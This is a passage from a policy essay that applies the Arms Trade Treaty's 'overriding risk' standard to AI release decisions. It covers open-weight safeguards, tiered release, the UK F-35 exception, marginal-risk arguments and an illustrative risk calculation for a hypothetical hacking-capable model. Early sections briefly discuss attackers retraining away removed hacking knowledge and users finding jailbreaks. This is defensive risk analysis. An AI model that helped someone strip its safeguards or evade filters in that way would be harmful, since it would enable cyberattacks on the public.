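To undo this safeguard, an attacker has to teach the model what it is missing, which takes suitable material and some skill. Switching off a filter or training away a refusal would not be enough. However, much hacking material is public, and a model that can search the web may not need to have memorised it. A lower score on a hacking test at release does not show how quickly someone could restore the ability. To find out, the developer could give a team a fixed budget to retrain the model on attack material, then repeat the hacking test. Toh and Jain regard this kind of test, in which people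 deliberately try to train a safeguard away, as the one that matters for open-weight releases.

Removing hacking knowledge from a model's weights takes it from defenders as well as attackers. With hosted access, a provider can instead block hacking requests from the public and still let vetted defenders make them.

### Staged and tiered release

In a staged release, a developer widens access in steps and checks for problems before each one, much as an exporter might ship an order of weapon sights in batches. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 through hosted access first and planned to publish the weights within 11 days. That is enough time to run many automated tests, but not to learn much about how people misuse a model. A pause reduces risk only if the developer is prepared to stop the release when the results are bad.

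Tiered proposals set conditions according to how dangerous a model is. Özcan and colleagues favour this approach and argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because models are improving quickly.

Toh and Jain set out their tiers in more detail:

- **AI for Learning** covers models of deliberately limited ability for education. Anyone could download these and use them anonymously.
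- **AI for Exploration** covers more capable models for research and business. Users would register, and identity checks and monitoring would tighten as capability rose.
- **Full-Scale Frontier AI** covers the most capable models. Only vetted organisations could use these, the provider would log their use, and nobody could download the weights.

An assessor would rate each model on its capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The model would go into the strictest tier that any rating indicated, so a developer could not avoid controls by describing a powerful model as educational. Toh and Jain want independent bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to certify the result.

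The top tier would sacrifice real benefits. Toh and Jain acknowledge that open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it to neglected languages, reproduce research, audit the model independently and depend less on a few large companies. Özcan and colleagues note that few studies measure the economic effects of advanced open-weight models specifically, which makes these losses hard to weigh against the reduction in misuse. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. Models have become far more capable since then, so that conclusion is now a weak argument against a top tier.

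The boundary of the top tier is also a problem because Toh and Jain apply it to models "at or near the frontier", and the frontier moves. A model that regulators restrict this year could fall into the middle tier next year without becoming any less dangerous. Regulators would have good reason to relax the controls if defences had improved or if attackers could already get similar help elsewhere, but not just because a company had a better model behind its own filters.

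### Which safeguards to count

A decision-maker should let a safeguard lower the estimated risk only if it will still work after release and someone will check that it does. Other safeguards may be worth having, but they should not change the estimate. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) observes that an inadequate safeguard can itself be a source of risk. For example, a minister who trusts an ineffective training course may approve an arms sale that they would otherwise have refused.

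Training that begins after the weapon sights are delivered should count for nothing at the start, when the army already has the equipment and its soldiers have not changed. A promise to use the sights lawfully should count only if embassy staff or others will follow what the army does with them. The right to inspect a storeroom helps against theft but reveals little about night raids.

An assessor can credit a classifier as a safeguard on a hosted model if testers keep trying to defeat it and the provider fixes the weaknesses they find. Neither classifiers nor trained refusals should get any credit against deliberate misuse of open weights. Moonshot's removal of training material deserves some credit, but only for the reduction in hacking ability that remains after a competent team has tried to reverse it. Until someone runs that test, an assessor should treat any fall in the model's hacking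 score at release as an upper limit on what the safeguard achieved.

A provider can still withdraw a hosted model after release, but this power reduces risk only if the provider looks for reasons to use it. Article 7(7) is weak because it does not require the exporter to look. A provider could do better by setting review dates in advance and stating which findings would lead it to restrict or withdraw the model. The Dutch government's six-month interval would probably be too long, because users find new jailbreaks quickly. The provider should also publish enough of each review for outsiders to judge it, which Dutch ministers declined to do.

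## What overriding risk means and how it is weighed

British officials have predicted what the army will do with the 200 weapon sights and considered how training or inspections might change that. They still have to decide whether the remaining risk is bad enough to refuse the sale. Under Article 7(3) of the Arms Trade Treaty, they must refuse if they find an "overriding risk" of any of the negative consequences in Article 7(1). The phrase had no settled meaning in international law when negotiators adopted it. Governments and lawyers have since read it in at least four ways, one of which lets a state approve an export despite a serious risk of war crimes.

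### Article 7, clause by clause

Article 7(1)(a) asks the exporting state to assess whether the arms "would contribute to or undermine peace and security". In *Art.7 Export and Export Assessment*, a chapter of the Oxford commentary on the treaty, Casey-Maslen, Clapham and colleagues (2016) point out that the United Nations Charter refers to "international" peace and security, but Article 7 omits that word. An exporter may therefore count effects on order within the buyer's country, and even on the exporter's own security. But the contribution has to come from the particular weapons being exported. An army facing an invasion may badly need air defences, but this does not justify selling it weapon sights unless the sights would help. A small shipment may also make too little difference to count.

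Article 7(1)(b) requires the state to assess whether the arms "could be used to" commit or facilitate a serious violation of humanitarian law, a serious violation of human rights law, a terrorist offence or an offence of transnational organised crime. One violation is enough. "Facilitate" covers weapons that don't directly cause the injury, such as rifles that soldiers use to round up villagers whom others later execute. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Interpreting the Arms Trade Treaty* (2019) takes the word to mean "make easier", and gives the example of armoured vehicles that carry detainees to a prison where sexual violence is taking place.

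The two parts use different verbs, and Casey-Maslen and colleagues think the negotiators did this deliberately. "Would" implies an effect on peace and security must be highly probable, while "could" means a listed harm need only be possible. An exporter who says a sale will stabilise a region therefore has to prove more than a critic who warns that the army may misuse the weapons. However, almost any weapon could be used unlawfully, so a possible harm cannot be enough to refuse a sale, and Article 7(3) has to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones.

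Article 7(4) requires the exporter to take gender-based violence into account, along with serious violence against women and children, but the exporter has to refuse the transfer only if the act also falls under one of the harms in Article 7(1)(b). Several delegations had wanted a separate criterion for gender-based violence, but the Holy See and some Middle Eastern and North African states opposed it. The lack of one may make little difference in practice. The Harvard clinic argues that gender-based violence is always a serious human rights violation when state agents commit it, or when the state fails to take proper steps to prevent, investigate and punish it.

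After considering mitigation, the exporting state "determines" whether an overriding risk remains. That verb leaves the judgement to the exporter, but states must apply treaties in good faith, so the decision must at least be reasonable.

### How "overriding" entered the treaty

In 2010 negotiators discussed whether a "substantial" or a "clear" risk should lead to refusal. The chair's draft of July 2011 used "substantial". It required refusal on any of eight grounds, including damage to the buyer's economic development, and did not mention benefits that might outweigh the risk.

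In the draft of 3 July 2012, "overriding" described a presumption instead of a risk. A substantial risk that the recipient would use the arms for serious violations of international law created an "overriding presumption against authorization", while a substantial risk of other bad results, such as corruption, created only a "strong presumption". By 26 July, a new draft had dropped both presumptions and required exporters to refuse an export if they found an "overriding risk" of the listed violations. It also required them to assess separately whether the export would contribute to peace and security, a benefit they could weigh against the risk.

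Several states were still trying to replace "overriding" with "substantial" at the final conference in March 2013. According to Casey-Maslen and colleagues, at least one influential state wanted to keep the option of arming governments under pressure, or in some cases armed groups, despite a risk of misuse. This history favours a reading that allows balancing, because the negotiators had a clear alternative and did not adopt it. But states that had wanted "substantial" continued to favour that meaning after the treaty kept "overriding".

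### Four readings

On the balancing reading, a risk is overriding if the harm outweighs the export's contribution to peace and security. The British government has defended this reading in court. Amnesty International has described Article 7 similarly, but says the exporter must demonstrate a positive contribution and show that the possible harms are not "so grave and likely as to override" it. The best argument for balancing is that the treaty would hardly need to mention a contribution to peace and security if only the level of harm mattered. The usual dictionary meaning of "overriding", more important than any other consideration, also supports this reading.

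When Switzerland and Liechtenstein joined the Arms Trade Treaty, they declared that "overriding risk" "encompasses" a duty to refuse an export if one of the negative consequences listed in the treaty is more likely than not, even after mitigation. The word "encompasses" may leave room for refusals at lower probabilities. Switzerland based its reading on the treaty's other language versions as well as the English, and the French version uses "prépondérant", which can mean "predominant".

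New Zealand declared that it would refuse any export that carried a substantial risk of a listed consequence. Canada also wrote "substantial" into its law. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers that reading "overriding" as "clear" or "substantial" fits the treaty's aim of reducing human suffering.

The Harvard clinic proposes that a risk is overriding if mitigation cannot eliminate it or substantially reduce it. Taken literally, this would forbid an export with a very slight risk that nobody could reduce further. The clinic seems to have larger risks in mind, because it doubts that any measure could adequately reduce a "clear or substantial" risk of serious human rights violations. It also argues that an export carrying such a risk can hardly contribute to peace and security, which it takes to include human welfare. That goes too far, because rifles might save a town from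 massacre even if some of the defenders later shot prisoners.

Suppose officials estimate a 30% chance that soldiers would use the sights in a serious violation. No available measure would lower that chance, but the sights would also help the army resist an invasion.

| An overriding risk is one where | Supported by | Must officials refuse the sights? | Can benefits justify the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
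| Harm outweighs the contribution to peace and security | British government, Amnesty International | Only if the harm outweighs the help against the invasion | Yes |
| Harm is more likely than not after mitigation | Switzerland, Liechtenstein | Probably not | Not above 50% |
| The risk is substantial | New Zealand | Yes, if 30% is substantial | No |
| Mitigation cannot substantially reduce the risk | Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic | Yes | No |

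Only the balancing reading lets a state accept a grave risk in exchange for a benefit, but it is not always the most lenient reading. If the sights were useless against the invasion, a state that balanced honestly would refuse to export them at a 30% risk, while the Swiss test would probably allow the export. Casey-Maslen and colleagues think the wording is ambiguous enough that a fixed threshold could become the authoritative interpretation if enough states insisted on one. Britain, a large exporter, has since argued for the opposite.

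### The British exception for F-35 parts

In September 2024 Britain found a clear risk that Israel might use British equipment in serious violations of humanitarian law, but still allowed some of that equipment to reach Israel. The High Court's judgment in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade* (2025) sets out how ministers reached that decision.

Officials began reviewing licences for Israel two days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. As late as June 2024 they judged that Israel was committed to obeying humanitarian law. In July they changed their minds, mainly because of Israel's treatment of detainees and the war's effects on civilians, including damage to water and sanitation. On 29 August the Foreign Secretary advised that there was a clear risk of serious violations, which he called "the only conclusion available to him".

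Under the British criteria, the government does not license an export that carries such a risk. On 2 September the business secretary suspended about 30 of roughly 350 licences, but he exempted parts for the F-35 fighter, except those identifiable as going to Israel. Britain is one of eight partners in the F-35 programme and the largest supplier of parts after the United States. It is the only source of many parts, including ejection seats. Israel, a customer of the programme, draws spares from a shared global pool, so a British part can end up in an Israeli aircraft without British officials knowing.

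The Defence Secretary had advised in July that Britain could not withhold parts from Israel without affecting the whole programme. He wrote that even a brief disruption would have "a profound impact on international peace and security" and undermine American confidence in Britain and NATO.

The "clear risk" criterion does not let a minister weigh such considerations against the risk. Officials therefore told the business secretary that he could either apply the criteria to the F-35 parts or depart from them. He departed from them, relying on a sentence in the 2021 statement of the criteria that allows for "specific measures" in specific cases.

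The government still had to explain why the exception was consistent with the Arms Trade Treaty. It argued that Article 7 provides for balancing, and that the danger of suspending the supply of parts outweighed their possible misuse. It said the danger would be immediate, whereas misuse was uncertain and Israel could continue the war without F-35s.

Britain did take one step that resembles mitigation when it stopped exporting parts that were identifiably for Israel. Ministers also considered asking the other partners to cut off Israel's supply, but concluded that the partners would not agree. The judges thought this conclusion rational, partly because of evidence they heard in secret.

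### The Al-Haq litigation

Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights organisation, went to court in December 2023 and later turned its case into a challenge to the exception. It argued that Article 7 prohibits any export that is more likely than not to lead to a serious violation. On 30 June 2025 the High Court refused permission for the claim. Parliament has not made the Arms Trade Treaty part of domestic law. The judges held that it was not for them to decide whether the exception complied with the treaty, so the litigation left the meaning of "overriding risk" unsettled.

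Al-Haq also argued that ministers had weighed the consequences of suspending exports of the parts without trying to assess how many violations the parts might contribute to, or how grave these might be. The Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal on 12 November in *Al-Haq v Secretary Of State for Business and Trade* (2025). It held that ministers could rationally skip this assessment because they could take the view that the need for the parts would prevail "whatever risks were set on the other side of the balance".

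If one consideration prevails regardless of what is weighed against it, nobody has compared the two. Lady Justice Andrews, who had considered the appeal on paper, gave a more careful defence, writing that the answer is sometimes obvious without detailed measurement and noting that the government had not claimed that its reasons could never be outweighed. Her defence would be convincing if ministers had said how bad the violations would have to be before they stopped supplying the parts. CAAT's *Court of Appeal refuses Al-Haq permission to appeal regarding arms licences* objects that the government could give "no upper limit" to the crimes it would tolerate, and refused to give one when asked. Without a limit, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would have changed the decision.

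The domestic case appears to be over. The Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), which brought the claim with Al-Haq, says on its case page, *UK weapons exports to Israel*, that the ruling "cannot be further challenged in the courts". In September 2026 GLAN (2026) called for an independent inquiry into the government's method, saying it allowed the government to find a violation only if Israel reported its own crime. The High Court described the government's process as careful and thorough, but an earlier ruling had kept the method out of the case, so neither court decided whether the method was sound.

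British policy has since become stricter for other equipment. *UK nearly triples blocked arms export licences to Israel as policy tightens* (Eichner, 2026) reports that the government had suspended or refused more than 80 licences by late September 2026. In a 15 October answer, included in UK Parliament's *Israel* (2026), a Foreign Office minister said the government would no longer approve items that might be used in Gaza or would materially contribute to Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. A review of existing licences had led to no further suspensions.

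Parts for the shared F-35 pool remain largely exempt. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, has suggested marking British parts as not intended for Israeli aircraft, as she says the Dutch do. The High Court accepted in 2025 that Britain could not stop the programme from supplying Israel on its own, so this might need the other partners' consent. If it worked, it would considerably weaken the government's case, because ministers would no longer have to choose between arming Israel and disrupting the programme.

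### How companies justify AI releases

AI developers use three kinds of argument to justify a release, and they often combine them.

A net-benefit argument compares all the good a release is likely to do with all the harm. Anthropic makes such an argument in its regular risk reports. This kind of argument is close to the balancing reading of Article 7, but a company can count far more benefits. The only benefit Article 7 mentions is a contribution to peace and security, and faster programming and cheaper medical research would not obviously contribute to that.

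A threshold argument leaves benefits out. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, made the release of a dangerous model depend on its safeguards. New Zealand's reading of "overriding risk" works similarly. A threshold is easier to check than a net-benefit claim, but Britain's "clear risk" criterion was also a threshold, and ministers made an exception when the consequences of keeping to it looked too serious.

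A marginal-risk argument compares the world after the release with the world without it. If criminals can already get the same help elsewhere, the release adds little risk even if the model is dangerous. This reasoning mostly fails under the law on helping another state to break international law. Casey-Maslen and colleagues cite the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, which holds that assistance that contributed significantly to a violation can be unlawful even if the violation would have happened anyway. Casey-Maslen and colleagues think "facilitate" in Article 7 should be no harder to satisfy than this standard.

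Governments still argue that stopping a particular export would make little difference. Dutch government lawyers said that Israel could easily find F-35 parts elsewhere, and British government lawyers said that it could keep fighting without F-35s. The High Court also observed that the grave risk to life in Gaza "would not be removed by suspension" of British parts exports when it rejected a claim that those exports would facilitate crimes.

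### Marginal risk since 2024

The term became prominent in AI policy during the 2024 debate about open-weight models. In February of that year, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that research on the dangers of these models often lacked a proper comparison. For example, a study might find that a model could explain a step in making a pathogen but not check whether a search engine explained it equally well.

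Kapoor and colleagues proposed a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk these models add to what already exists. An assessor should describe the threat, then establish how serious it already is and how well existing defences work without open models. The assessor should then look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues applied this framework to earlier studies and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk of open models.

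The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reasoned similarly when it declined to recommend restrictions in July 2024, but it added that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to publish another.

In 2024, people mainly used the concept of marginal risk to demand evidence from those who wanted restrictions. Developers now also use it to justify their own releases, often comparing a new model with other models instead of with a search engine, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss-120b. Anthropic requires extra approval for a release that depends heavily on marginal risk, which is a sensible precaution because the argument is easy to abuse.

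The main danger is that the point of comparison keeps moving. Kimi K3, for example, scored eight points more than the best earlier open-weight model on the test of attacks on browser software. The release added a modest amount of risk compared with that model, but much more compared with a world with no capable open-weight models. If every developer compares its model only with the latest one, small increases can add up to a large one that nobody assessed. Ten releases that each made attackers 5% more effective than the last would together make them about 63% more effective.

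A developer could guard against this by reporting two comparisons, one with the best model already available and one with what attackers could do on a fixed earlier date. The first would show what the release adds, and the second how much attackers' capabilities have grown in total since that date. Neither would settle who should stop, since no single developer caused the whole increase. But a regulator could use the second to decide when the whole industry needed stricter rules.

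### What the treaty's rule could add

Article 7 would give AI developers a list of harms written by someone else. Companies already name categories of danger in their policies, but each chooses its own and can revise them. With a common list, a developer could not stop tracking a harm because of a bad test result, and outsiders could compare two companies' decisions. The word "facilitate" also suits AI, because a model is usually at least one step away from the injury. For example, a model that writes a convincing email to a hospital clerk makes it easier for an attacker to shut the hospital down.

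The difference between "would" and "could" might be just as useful. On Casey-Maslen and colleagues' reading, a developer would have to show that a benefit was highly probable before counting it, but would have to include any possible harm in the assessment. A company that writes its own net-benefit case can instead count cures that may never arrive while dismissing attacks that have not happened yet.

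Article 7 also requires the exporter to consider mitigation before deciding whether the remaining risk is overriding. Applied to AI, this rule would prevent a developer from using one safety case for every form of a model's release. Filters and account checks protect only hosted access, so the developer would have to weigh the remaining risk of each form separately.

A state that finds an overriding risk "shall not authorize" the export, whereas Anthropic's weapons thresholds do not oblige the company to withhold a model. A duty to refuse would matter most when a release was commercially attractive but its safeguards were not ready. However, the duty's value depends on the definition of overriding risk. British ministers never found such a risk in the F-35 exports, so in their view the duty never arose.

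### Is the phrase too vague to borrow?

States still disagree about "overriding risk" more than 13 years after they adopted the term. Critics can reasonably object that an AI company would interpret it to permit whatever the company had already decided to do.

A company or regulator that borrowed the rule could avoid its ambiguity by choosing one reading and publishing it in advance, as New Zealand, Switzerland and Liechtenstein did. ATT Monitor, a civil-society project that follows the treaty, argues that a specific threshold such as "substantial risk" would lead to more consistent decisions. Casey-Maslen and colleagues agree, but they see this as a reason to adopt such a threshold, not as evidence that the treaty already contains one. Officials would all apply the same test, though they would still disagree about borderline cases.

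The choice of reading would matter most for open weights. Under the Harvard clinic's reading, a developer could almost never publish a model that carried a clear risk of serious misuse, because few safeguards still work after publication. Under the balancing reading, it could publish the same model if the benefits were large enough. New Zealand's test would fall between these, and its result would depend on how much risk counted as substantial. A government that told developers only to avoid "overriding risk" would let them choose the reading, and so largely decide for themselves whether they could publish.

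### Benefits that can outweigh anything

A more serious weakness of balancing is that a large enough benefit can match any risk. Britain weighed NATO's security against possible war crimes in Gaza, and nobody could say how many crimes would have been too many. An AI company might claim that a release will keep democratic countries ahead of their rivals or speed up the search for a cancer treatment. Benefits this large and uncertain could justify almost any release. Andrew Clapham, who co-wrote the commentary, warned that such reasoning comes close to claiming that "the end justifies the means".

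One way to limit this is to count only the benefits of the particular release. If a company is deciding whether to publish a model's weights or offer hosted access, only the extra value of having the weights counts in favour of publishing. A hospital's ability to run the model without sending patients' records to anyone else would count, but cancer research that scientists could do through hosted access would not. This follows the commentary's view that the specific weapons must make a definite contribution to peace and security.

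A developer should measure a release's benefits against the same baseline as its risks. Developers sometimes argue that publishing a model adds little danger because similar models are already available. If that is true, the release probably adds little benefit as well, since hospitals and researchers can already use those models. The new model might still be cheaper or work better in a neglected language, but the developer would have to show this and could not simply claim the full benefits of open AI.

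The developer could also state in advance a level of harm that no benefit would justify. The British ministers had no such limit when they made an exception to the clear-risk criterion. Setting one would not fully solve the problem, because the criterion was itself meant to be such a limit. But the ministers had to announce the exception to Parliament and defend it in court, which is more than a company has to do when it revises its own policy.

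### Rare catastrophes

For AI, a test based only on likelihood would be too lenient about the worst harms and too strict about common ones. Under the Swiss reading, a developer would not clearly have to withhold a model with a 5% chance of enabling a pandemic, because the pandemic would not be more likely than not. If the same test covered fraud, it would forbid the release of almost any popular model, since at least one of its millions of users will almost certainly commit fraud.

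Severity has to count as well. A 1% chance of a million deaths means 10,000 expected deaths, whereas a 90% chance of ten deaths means nine. Amnesty International's version of the balancing reading includes both the likelihood and the gravity of the harm. A summary of the negotiators' discussions in July 2010 also refers to both the degree of risk and "the extent of its impact", and notes that the level of risk would depend on the criterion in question. An AI rule could likewise require refusal at a much lower probability for mass deaths than for a single serious crime.

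Such a rule would still need a probability, and nobody has a reliable way to estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. A developer that wanted to publish could choose 0.01% instead of 1%, and outsiders would have little evidence to contradict it. Asking the developer for a range and basing the decision on its upper end would help, but only if someone else could challenge the range.

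For the worst harms, capability thresholds are therefore probably a better basis for refusal than an estimate of overriding risk. Testers can measure whether a model helps a novice plan how to make a pathogen, even if they cannot say how many novices would try. Article 7's reasoning is more useful for serious harms that happen often enough to leave a record, such as fraud and attacks on poorly defended networks. A provider can count past cases, estimate how many more a release would cause, and compare that with specific benefits.

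## A worked assessment of one model under three forms of release

Numbers make it easier to see how different readings of "overriding risk" lead to different release decisions. Suppose a company has trained a model, Heron, that is very good at cyberattack. All the figures for its risks and benefits are illustrative, though published research can help check whether some of them are plausible.

Real models have reached a similar level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find new flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. We assume that Heron can do the same.

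### Heron's risks and benefits

The company first checks whether anything forbids the release outright, as an arms exporter would. It knows of no customer who plans a crime, and its own policy lets it release a model this capable if the safeguards are strong enough. It then considers how likely misuse is. Heron has broken into well-defended test networks, and criminals have used earlier models in real attacks.

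Next the company lists the diversion routes for each form of release. It counts its customer checks, filters and monitoring as safeguards only for vetted and hosted access.

The company then estimates how much each form of release would add to the chance of a single cyberattack costing $50 billion in the next year. It multiplies this added chance by $50 billion to get the expected loss. The company also estimates the benefits over the same year, such as cheaper programming and faster repair of software flaws.

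| | Vetted access | Hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added chance of a $50 billion attack | 0.05% | 0.4% | 3% |
| Expected loss | $25 million | $200 million | $1.5 billion |
| Benefits | $100 million | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Benefits minus expected loss | $75 million | $1.8 billion | $1.5 billion |

### The verdict under three rules

A net-benefit rule allows a release if its benefits exceed its expected loss. All three forms pass, and hosted access has the largest net benefit. Compared with hosted access, publishing the weights would bring another $1 billion in benefits but add $1.3 billion to the expected loss. A company that considered only whether publication did more good than harm would miss that hosted access is the better choice.

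The Swiss reading of the Arms Trade Treaty requires refusal when harm is more likely than not. It also allows all three forms of release, since even a 3% chance of harm is far below 50%.

The company could instead refuse any form of release that adds more than a 1% chance of harm on this scale. Vetted and hosted access would pass, but open weights would fail even though their benefits are twice the expected loss. The case for this limit is that people could reasonably consider a 3% chance of losing $50 billion worse than a certain loss of $1.5 billion, although the expected loss is the same. One enormous attack might close hospitals and bankrupt companies that would have survived a smaller loss. The objection is that 1% is arbitrary and that a limit can block a release that would do more good than harm. In this example, ruling out open weights sacrifices no net benefit, because hosted access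 already has a higher net benefit.

### How far published estimates support the numbers

There is better evidence for how much damage the attack would cause than for how likely it is. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that WannaCry and NotPetya, two 2017 worms that spread from computer to computer and destroyed or locked data, caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage, and that worse versions could have caused around $100 billion. The paper uses a range of $10 billion to $150 billion for a major attack today, so $50 billion is a reasonable figure for Heron.

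Halstead and Righetti also surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They asked about a model that would let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers write the powerful exploits such a worm needs. If developers published its weights without safeguards, the median expert gave a 41% chance of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026. That was about 3.5 times the chance without such a model. The median superforecaster gave 15%, about three times the chance without it.

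These answers imply an added chance of roughly 29 percentage points for the experts and 10 for the superforecasters. Neither group estimated the chance of a $50 billion worm. If a quarter of these worms cost that much, which is only a guess, the added chance would be about 7 percentage points for the experts and 2.5 for the superforecasters. A figure of 3% for Heron is therefore plausible, and 10% is not absurd. But each round of the survey had only 17 to 21 respondents, and they answered before models became much better at hacking in 2026.

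Another survey suggests a lower risk. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports answers from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Spread evenly, that is about 4% a year for all AI systems together, and it includes disasters much smaller than a $50 billion attack, since 50 deaths is enough to count. Heron's 3% looks high by comparison, but those forecasters were not assuming that anyone would publish a model like Heron.

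The much lower risks for hosted and vetted access have the weakest support. Halstead and Righetti's median respondents thought safeguards would reduce the risk compared with open weights, but individual respondents disagreed widely about how much. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does give figures for each form of release. It estimates how much cybercrime a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add in a year. For each kind of attack, it multiplies the number of extra attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. For example, 5,000 extra ransomware attacks on large companies, with a 60% success rate and $4 million in damage per success, would cost $12 billion.

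Anterola and colleagues' total is about $136 billion a year with open weights, $39 billion with filtered public access and $0.3 billion with vetted access. The differences come from multipliers that they chose themselves and describe as uncited, so the totals do not confirm Heron's numbers. To replace the multipliers and possibly confirm those numbers, auditors would need to measure how often false identities pass customer checks, how often users get past filters, and how often criminals take over accounts.

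### Why no official limit settles the matter

Some industries have numerical limits on risk. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. American aviation guidance allows a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours.

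A company could not simply copy these limits, because they cover different harms and come from industries with long records of how equipment fails. If the company applied the nuclear limit of 0.01% to a $50 billion attack, even vetted access to Heron would exceed it, at 0.05%. The choice of limit can therefore affect the release decision more than any of the company's tests.

AI rules offer little help with the probability. Anterola and colleagues note that California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The law does not specify how unlikely a company must make such harm. Company policies are no more exact. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one framework 0% on whether it states its risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues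 that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently.

The 1% limit for Heron is therefore a policy choice. It implies that the company will tolerate an expected loss of up to $500 million a year from attacks of this size, and stating it in those terms at least lets other people object to it.

### Changing the inputs

If the added risk from open weights were 10% instead of 3%, the expected loss would rise to $5 billion, exceeding the $3 billion in benefits, so the net-benefit rule would also prohibit open weights. The break-even added risk is 6%. The more-likely-than-not rule would still allow publication.

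A company that believes the risk "could be as high as 10%" has to decide how much weight to give that possibility. If 3% and 10% seem equally likely, the average is 6.5% and publication fails. If 10% has a one-in-five chance of being right, the average is 4.4% and publication passes, with a net benefit of $800 million. A cautious company might avoid this judgement by using the upper figure, but it should then do the same for the other forms of release. If all three estimates are too low by the same factor, hosted access adds about 1.3% and fails the 1% limit as well. Only vetted access would pass, at about 0.17%.

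The case for hosted access also depends on how well the safeguards work. In the original example, they reduce the added risk by a factor of 7.5 compared with open weights. If they only halved it, hosted access would add 1.5% and exceed the limit. Its net benefit would fall to $1.25 billion, below the $1.5 billion for open weights. In Anterola and colleagues' figures, open weights cause about 3.5 times as much harm as filtered access. Applying that ratio to Heron gives hosted access an added risk of 0.87%, narrowly within the limit, and a net benefit only slightly higher than that of open weights.

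If an attack caused $10 billion of harm, the bottom of Halstead and Righetti's range, open weights would have a higher net benefit than hosted access, at $2.7 billion compared with $1.96 billion. If it caused $150 billion of harm, the expected loss from open weights would be $4.5 billion, and they would fail the net-benefit rule. The company set its 1% probability limit for harm of about $50 billion, so it would need a different limit in each case.

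The example also leaves out ordinary cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that this harm builds up over many incidents, whereas companies' safety frameworks usually focus on single large ones. Another $1.5 billion a year in small thefts and frauds would cancel the net benefit of publishing Heron, and that is only about 1% of Anterola and colleagues' total for open weights. Their total is probably too high, because it ignores the attacks that defenders would prevent with the same model. But leaving out ordinary cybercrime would still matter unless the total were about 90 times too high.

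### If an equal open model is coming anyway

The company might argue that a competitor will soon publish an equally capable model, so attackers would get the same help whatever the company does with Heron. If this removes three quarters of the added risk from open weights, the remaining 0.75% is under the 1% limit, and the expected loss is $375 million.

But users could turn to the competitor's model too, so the benefits of publishing also fall by three quarters, from $3 billion to $750 million, leaving a net benefit of $375 million. Hosted access also loses three quarters of its value, but its net benefit is still higher, at $450 million. If the company discounted only the risk of publishing, publishing would wrongly look like the best choice, with a net benefit of more than $2.6 billion.

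The reduction also depends on when the competitor publishes. If the risk is spread evenly over the year, publication at three months removes three quarters of it. At four months, the added risk from Heron is exactly 1%, and any later date puts it over the limit. The AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months, and Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate of six months to a year for open models in general. On either estimate, a competitor would probably publish too late to bring Heron under the limit.

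Assuming an even spread is generous, because Halstead and Righetti expect a new model to raise the risk most clearly in the first weeks and months, before users patch the flaws it finds. A competitor's later model would remove little of that early risk.

### What the written decision should record

A written record lets someone who disagrees with the decision find the assumption responsible. For Heron, it might contain the following entries.

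| Entry | What the company might write |
|---|---|
| Harms considered | One cyberattack costing $50 billion within a year. Smaller crimes would add to the loss, but we have no reliable estimate. |
| Evidence | Heron's test results, the type of attacker we chose before testing, and a range and reasons for each risk estimate. |
| Diversion routes | Stolen weights, shared accounts and false claims about security testing. With open weights, we assume every capable group has a copy. |
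| Mitigations counted | Customer checks, filters and monitoring for vetted and hosted access, at the success rates our testers measured. None for open weights. |
| Rule applied | Refuse any form with a central estimate above 1%, then choose the remaining form with the highest net benefit. Decision: hosted access. |
| Facts that would reopen it | Theft of the weights, a serious jailbreak that we cannot fix within a week, or publication of an equal open model. We will review the decision after three months in any case. |

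Hosted access might fail if the company used the upper end of its range instead of its central estimate, so the company should choose between the two before it sees the results. It should also decide in advance which test results would imply a risk above 1%, since nobody can observe a 1% chance directly. For example, it might decide not to publish the weights if Heron breaks into a defended test network in more than one of ten attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) suggests using limits on risk in this way, to help set capability thresholds.

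The evidence entry should also break each probability into parts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) separates the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. The experts consulted for the paper disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now, but argue that publishing numbers helps experts find out where they disagree. A reader of Heron's record might, for example, accept the test results but think the company had assumed too few attackers.

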